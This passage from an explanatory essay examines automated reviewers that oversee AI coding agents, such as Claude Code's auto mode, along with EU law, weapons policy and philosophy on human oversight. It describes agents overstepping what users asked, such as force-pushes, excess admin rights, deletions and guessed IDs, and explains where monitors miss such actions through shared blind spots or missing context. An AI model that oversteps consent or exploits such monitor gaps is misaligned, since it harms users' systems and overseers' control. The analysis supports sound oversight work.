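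The 17% miss rate represents about 9 misses out of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these 52 cases to tune the fast filter, which probably made the filter look better than it would on new ones. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

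The miss rate also depends on the test. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous. Overreach is harder to recognise because the agent is trying to help with the task.

### Why consent is hard to judge

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes that colleagues will review). The agent tries to force-push, which replaces the shared history of the work and can erase other people's changes. The reviewer identifies the force-push as risky but treats the request to clean up as permission. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved a similar action once before.

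A reviewer can usually see the danger in a command, but the limits of the user's consent often aren't written down. Someone who asks for a clean-up has agreed to some changes and not others, and the request doesn't show which. The reviewer's view is also restricted, so if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

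A stricter reviewer would create other problems. Anthropic tested one that saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The company also tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Less harm in real use?

Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval used flagged sessions from May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

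These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, including 63 each with serious harm, all of them flagged. If the safety system also flagged 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though serious harm was equally common in both. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the system flagged in each mode or why it flagged them.

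Users also chose their own mode. Some may follow Anthropic's recommendation to keep manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. That could bias the comparison in favor of auto mode, but it could also be biased against auto mode if people give it longer and more ambitious tasks.

Grading by a model is a particular concern because the grader must judge partly whether the user consented to the action. If the grader, like the reviewer, treats "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, it will count the damage as requested, and the results won't show the reviewer's typical mistake. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the grader, or how it graded an action that a user hadn't asked for but knowingly approved at a prompt.

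The comparison is encouraging, but a convincing test would assign sessions to each mode at random and have people grade a sample without knowing the mode. Such a test matters more now that many users get auto mode without choosing it. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Shared blind spots

A second check adds little if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions and a reviewer misses 17. A second reviewer with the same miss rate but unrelated mistakes would miss about 3 of those 17. A copy of the first reviewer, given the same information, might miss nearly all of them. Claude Code's agent and its reviewer are both Claude models, so they may well misread some requests in the same way.

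Nuclear engineers call this a common cause failure. The UN nuclear agency's *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (IAEA, 2018) covers backups that differ from the main protection system, so that one fault is less likely to disable both. The 777 gets some of the same diversity by using older control rules. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a reviewer from another developer, though two models trained on similar text could still share mistakes. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer removes one way for an error to spread, but it doesn't prevent both models from making the same error independently.

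Two models can also fail together because neither has the information it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which the user asked for a specific command and auto mode allowed it. One command ran a deployment tool that also overwrote the program's source code. The other updated a database but also deleted three of its tables. The harmful steps were inside the tools, so a reviewer reading the command couldn't see them. A person would probably have missed them too.

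The proposed remedy is to run the command in an isolated copy first and give the reviewer a report of what changed. In these two tasks, the report gave the reviewer enough evidence to block the command, and the agent then found a safe way to finish the job. The typical report was under 1 kilobyte, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record, and the typical decision took about three seconds. The report resembles the consequence statement that helped human reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Two selected cases don't show how often this method would help, and a trial run can't safely reproduce some actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

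### New situations and unstated wishes

Rules protect only against dangers that somebody thought of. The van's monitor will stop it from hitting a wall but not from driving into a flooded underpass, unless engineers wrote a rule for flooding. A language model can apply a general rule to a case its designers never considered, but nobody can prove that it will do so correctly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it lacks context about the user's systems.

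For this reason, auto mode doesn't offer Simplex's guarantee, although the two look alike. Sha requires that the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, and that engineers have verified that the simple part responds in time and works despite the expected faults. Auto mode partly protects its reviewer from the agent and makes the agent wait for an answer, but the reviewer is itself a complex model that nobody has verified. Sha's sorting example works because checking that a list is in order is much easier than sorting it, but checking that a user would want a folder deleted can be as hard as deciding whether to delete it.

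The reviewer works best when the request itself contains the limit. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. The reviewer blocked this because it plainly exceeded the request. On the office server, the manager knows that a colleague on leave will want her drafts, but the agent and the reviewer don't know this and can't infer it from the instruction to free up 200 gigabytes.

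An agent can overstep such limits and still complete its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) therefore measures overstepping and task completion separately, using 500 scenarios in which the agent could go beyond the request. It also tests whether agents behave differently when the user states what they consent to.

The user's private knowledge is the strongest reason to keep a person involved, but an approval prompt is a poor way to draw on it. The manager might approve the deletion without thinking of her colleague. A specific question, such as whether anyone still needs the files in that colleague's folder, is more likely to remind her. The automated reviewer can block the deletion until the agent has asked.

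### What people still have to do

People have to decide what the automated reviewer should prevent. In auto mode, a company can list which code repositories, storage and services it trusts, and forbid some actions even when an employee asks for them. These choices involve more than technical knowledge. The engineers who built Auto GCAS ranked its goals as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. They put non-interference above preventing collisions because pilots wouldn't have accepted a system that kept interrupting them. Pilots can choose a setting with smaller safety margins for low flying.

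People also have to handle the exceptions. If the reviewer blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 500 of them will have two needless blocks on average. It would take about 5,000 such actions for scattered false alarms to reach the twenty blocks that trigger a return to manual approval. A return therefore usually means that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't, or that the reviewer keeps making the same mistake. The user has to find out which, and may not have looked at the task for hours.

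People who handle only the exceptions don't see the harmful actions that the reviewer allowed, so someone has to audit its decisions. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful and the reviewer performs as it did in Anthropic's tests. It blocks 83 harmful actions and about 40 harmless ones, so an auditor who reads the blocked actions will quickly learn about false rejections. The 17 harmful actions it misses are spread among nearly 9,900 allowed actions, and a random sample of 300 of these has about a 60% chance of including none of the 17. Auditors will learn more by concentrating on irreversible actions and by planting test errors, as managers can do for human reviewers.

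They also need to repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the agent or the reviewer. With runtime assurance, engineers can replace the complex controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, because the mechanism's guarantee holds whatever the controller does. An automated reviewer for AI agents has no such guarantee, and a new agent may make mistakes the reviewer has never been tested on.

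## What do law and ethics require of the human?

European law requires that people be able to understand, override and stop AI systems used for certain sensitive purposes. US military policy requires that commanders be able to exercise judgment over the use of force. Neither requires a person to approve every action. Philosophers disagree about whether these requirements are enough, and experiments give reason to doubt that a legal duty to supervise makes people supervise well.

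### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, governs human oversight. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Others are used for listed purposes in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. An agent that tidies an office server would normally fall outside the rule, even if it deleted many folders.

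Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
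- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a button or similar procedure

The provider can build these abilities into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

The list does not require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, so a human-on-the-loop system can comply. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A regulator could argue that "effectively" implies a minimum, but a provider might equally argue that a clear screen, a training manual and a stop button are enough.

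The duty concerning automation bias is especially modest. Overseers must be able to stay aware of the bias, but in the flight simulations described earlier, training people about it did not change their rate of omission errors. The stop button requirement is more demanding because the system must stop in a safe state. A recruitment system can usually stop safely with applications unread, but a system that controls a town's water supply can do so only if something else keeps the water flowing.

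A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of false matches, but at least one will reject 19% of correct ones. Two people comparing the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, so more false matches will get through.

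EU or national law can set aside the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

### When the duties begin

Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for systems with the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the start was postponed because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates apply even if the standards are late again.

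Many older systems will be exempt, because a system already in use before the date that applies to it falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

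The European Commission has so far concentrated on which systems count as high-risk. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't make a system low-risk simply by adding a human reviewer, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The details of human involvement can help to show that a system does only narrow or preparatory work, which may qualify for an exemption.

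The draft also covers groups of agents. Suppose one agent extracts facts from job applications, another scores the candidates and a third writes the rejections. The provider can't avoid the rules by treating each agent as a separate minor tool, because the Commission would assess all three together as one system.

These guidelines aren't binding, and the European Commission plans separate guidance on how to meet the requirements. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reports that the final classification guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

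Fundamental rights impact assessments may reveal more about how organisations supervise their systems. The EU AI Act will require some organisations to complete one before using a high-risk system and to describe their human oversight in it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. The assessments won't show how well people do the checking, but authorities will be able to question organisations about the oversight they describe.

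### Decisions made solely by a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's highest court treats this as a general prohibition, so people don't have to object before it protects them.

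An organisation may automate such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or EU or national law authorises it. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* notes that organisations must then provide safeguards, which may include the right to human intervention. That intervention usually comes after the decision and works as an appeal. The applicant can supply facts the machine lacked, which a reviewer reading the same file beforehand couldn't do.

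A company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "confirm". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published by the Spanish regulator AEPD, quotes EU guidelines that require oversight to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers it accused of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

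As with permission prompts, how often a reviewer agrees with the machine doesn't show how carefully they check. An investigator would learn more from how long the reviewer spent on each case, what information they had and what happened when they disagreed with it.

The decision can also happen earlier than it appears. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 of the GDPR because the lender sent the refusal letter. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the judges noted that a low score led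 banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The court set no percentage for "strongly", so a lender that weighs the score against income and savings can't be sure whether its use of the score counts. The rule may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies automate a decision that a contract requires even when a person could make it. Freshfields, a law firm, expects agreement on the wider data package that contains this proposal in the first half of 2027.

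### Do oversight mandates work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found that they relied on abilities most people don't have. Some policies restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Drawing on earlier experiments, Green argued that people can't reliably perform any of these roles because they follow bad advice and override good advice.

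His second, more serious criticism is that an oversight rule can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. An agency that would struggle to defend the algorithm's accuracy can point to the official who has the final say, and so can the vendor.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) tested whether human overseers reject discriminatory AI recommendations. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system programmed to be fair, and others used a generic system whose recommendations discriminated. Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, whereas lawmakers hope that human overseers will reject discriminatory advice more often.

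Participants' own prejudices also affected the results. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but some remained. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they put their company's interests first and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Participants in the study might have been more careful if real jobs or loans had been at stake, but extra care wouldn't necessarily expose the discrimination. Suppose a system recommends 60% of men and 50% of women with equally good records. Each rejected woman may have some weakness in her file that makes the refusal look reasonable. A reviewer who sees one application at a time can't detect the pattern, because that requires comparing hundreds of decisions.

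Green's remedy is to put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public could review the case before approval. This is more demanding than Article 14, which doesn't itself require anyone to measure how people and the system perform together.

A defender of oversight rules could answer that most of the experiments show how people perform under poor conditions. Hossain's volunteers caught more unsafe requests when the screen gave them better information, and a minority of American judges improved on their algorithm. Abolishing the human role would lose those gains and might leave people with nobody to appeal to. That is a good reason to keep the role, but agencies should still have to test it, and Green's proposal allows for both.

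### Who decides to use a weapon?

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, explains in its *Defense Primer* on the policy that the requirement means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

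Suppose a commander switches on a ship's missile defence for two hours, restricted to fast objects approaching from the north. The system then selects and fires at each one without further approval. The commander has exercised judgment over the time, the area and the kind of target, but hasn't approved any particular shot. If a rule required approval of each shot, a missile might hit the ship before anyone could give it.

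The directive also requires the weapon to finish its attack within a period and area consistent with what the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against very fast or numerous attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

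The value of the commander's judgment depends on what she can foresee. If an airliner enters the area an hour after she decides, her decision protects it only if the weapon can recognise it or someone intervenes in time. Continued supervision can help, but the Patriot crews, who had the authority to hold fire, lacked the independent information they needed to use that authority.

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Its expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference due in November 2026. The group's 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons. In September 2025, forty-two countries declared the draft a sufficient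 basis for negotiations.

The United States has long preferred the word "judgment" to "control", and "judgment" leaves more room for weapons that choose targets after a person activates them. In 2025 the US and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 countries supported. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none is in force. The existing laws of war still apply, as do national policies such as the US directive on autonomous weapons.

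Some researchers doubt that a ban on autonomous weapons would protect civilians. Ronald Arkin (2010), a roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine has no fear or anger, and it can hold fire even when that risks its own destruction. If he is right, requiring a soldier to decide when to fire could lead to more civilian deaths.

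Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than people do might be wrong to use, because a person should deliberate before taking someone's life. Artillery complicates this objection, since a gunner may never know who a shell hits. But the gunner chooses where the shell lands, whereas an autonomous weapon may select a target that nobody had in mind. This difference shrinks as the weapon is restricted to a smaller area, a shorter time and a narrower set of targets.

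### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define control by two conditions, neither of which requires a person to trigger each action. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

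The conditions come from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On their account, people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that would respond to good reasons to act differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a person's mind to a system of people and machines.

An approval click doesn't guarantee control in this sense. If the office manager approves a deletion list that doesn't show which dataset is the only copy, the system has failed to track her reason for keeping that dataset, even though she authorised the deletion. Auto GCAS can meet this standard without any approval, because it pulls the aircraft up in line with the pilot's wish not to hit the ground, and engineers who understood its limits chose its priorities.

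The main practical difficulty is knowing when a system tracks people's reasons well enough. Those reasons also conflict, and the theory doesn't rank them for the engineer. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi may want to arrive quickly, the taxi's owner may want to save electricity, and a pedestrian wants the taxi to slow down.

Engineers can still test a version of the tracking condition. They could give the office agent two folders that are identical except for a note in one saying that no other copy exists. If the agent deletes both, it isn't responding to a fact that should change its decision. Such tests can cover only the reasons somebody thought to include, so they suit narrow tasks better than open-ended ones.

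### The moral crumple zone

Investigators tracing an action to a person can go wrong by simply choosing whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

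One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the wings lost lift. Much of the public discussion focused on his mistake, although the crew had suddenly been given control of an aircraft that normally flew itself. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computers to accept, and restarted when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

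The law can also hold the operator criminally responsible but not the company. The operator in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, while a prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

Operators can still be at fault on Elish's account. Someone who accepts a safety job has a duty to try to do it, and the Tempe operator was looking at her phone. But blaming the operator can end the inquiry before it reaches the managers who left her to work alone.

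Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, could make the blame placed on overseers more or less fair. A named overseer with good information, enough time and real authority can fairly answer for her decisions. If a company gives her 400 cases a day and a stop button, naming her mainly gives the company someone to blame. The Act requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, so a court could ask whether the employer did so before judging the employee.

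### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose full autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They describe a scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At the highest, an agent writes and runs its own code beyond any limits people have set. Their central argument is that risks to people grow with each step up the scale, because people give up some control each time. An error that would once have produced only a wrong sentence can lead to a mistaken payment or a deleted file, and the agent's next action may build on that error.

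They recommend stopping short of full autonomy and keeping agents within constraints, which preserves much of the benefit. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems, but a machine with authority to retaliate might have acted before anyone made that comparison.

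The opposing case rests on machines that already do less harm than people. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for the research institute RAND, simulated two policies for driverless cars in the US. One allowed the cars as soon as they were slightly safer than human drivers, and the other waited until they were nearly perfect. Waiting could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over several decades. The figure depends on assumptions about how fast the cars spread and improve, but the reasoning applies whenever a machine is safer than people and the alternative is to continue as before.

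Human approval can cause the same harm. Suppose an automatic rescue system saves ten people a year and kills one. Adding an approval step slows its responses, so it saves only four, though the reviewer prevents half of the deaths the system would cause. The net gain falls from nine lives a year to three and a half. The five and a half extra deaths are easy to overlook because no machine caused them.

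An opponent can reply that nobody knows these numbers for a general-purpose agent, because its tasks vary too much for a measure like Waymo's injuries per million miles. A fault in a widely used model can also appear everywhere the model is used at once, while human mistakes tend to be scattered. In 2026, agents acted on outside systems without authorisation, which makes this concern harder to dismiss.

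Mitchell and Ghosh's position also has a weakness. Human control prevents harm only if people use it well, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Waiting for approval doesn't always keep people safe either. An agent defending a hospital's network against a fast attack may have to disconnect a machine before anyone answers its request.

The two sides mostly have different machines in mind. The case for removing approval is strongest for a system with a narrow job and a measured record, such as an insulin pump or Auto GCAS, while full autonomy is hardest to defend for an agent that can choose its own methods and escape its limits. An agent that can only disconnect infected computers, with a log and a way to reconnect them, acts without approval but within limits that people set. Mitchell and Ghosh's argument gives little reason to forbid such an agent, but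 the harm-reduction argument doesn't justify letting it rewrite those limits.
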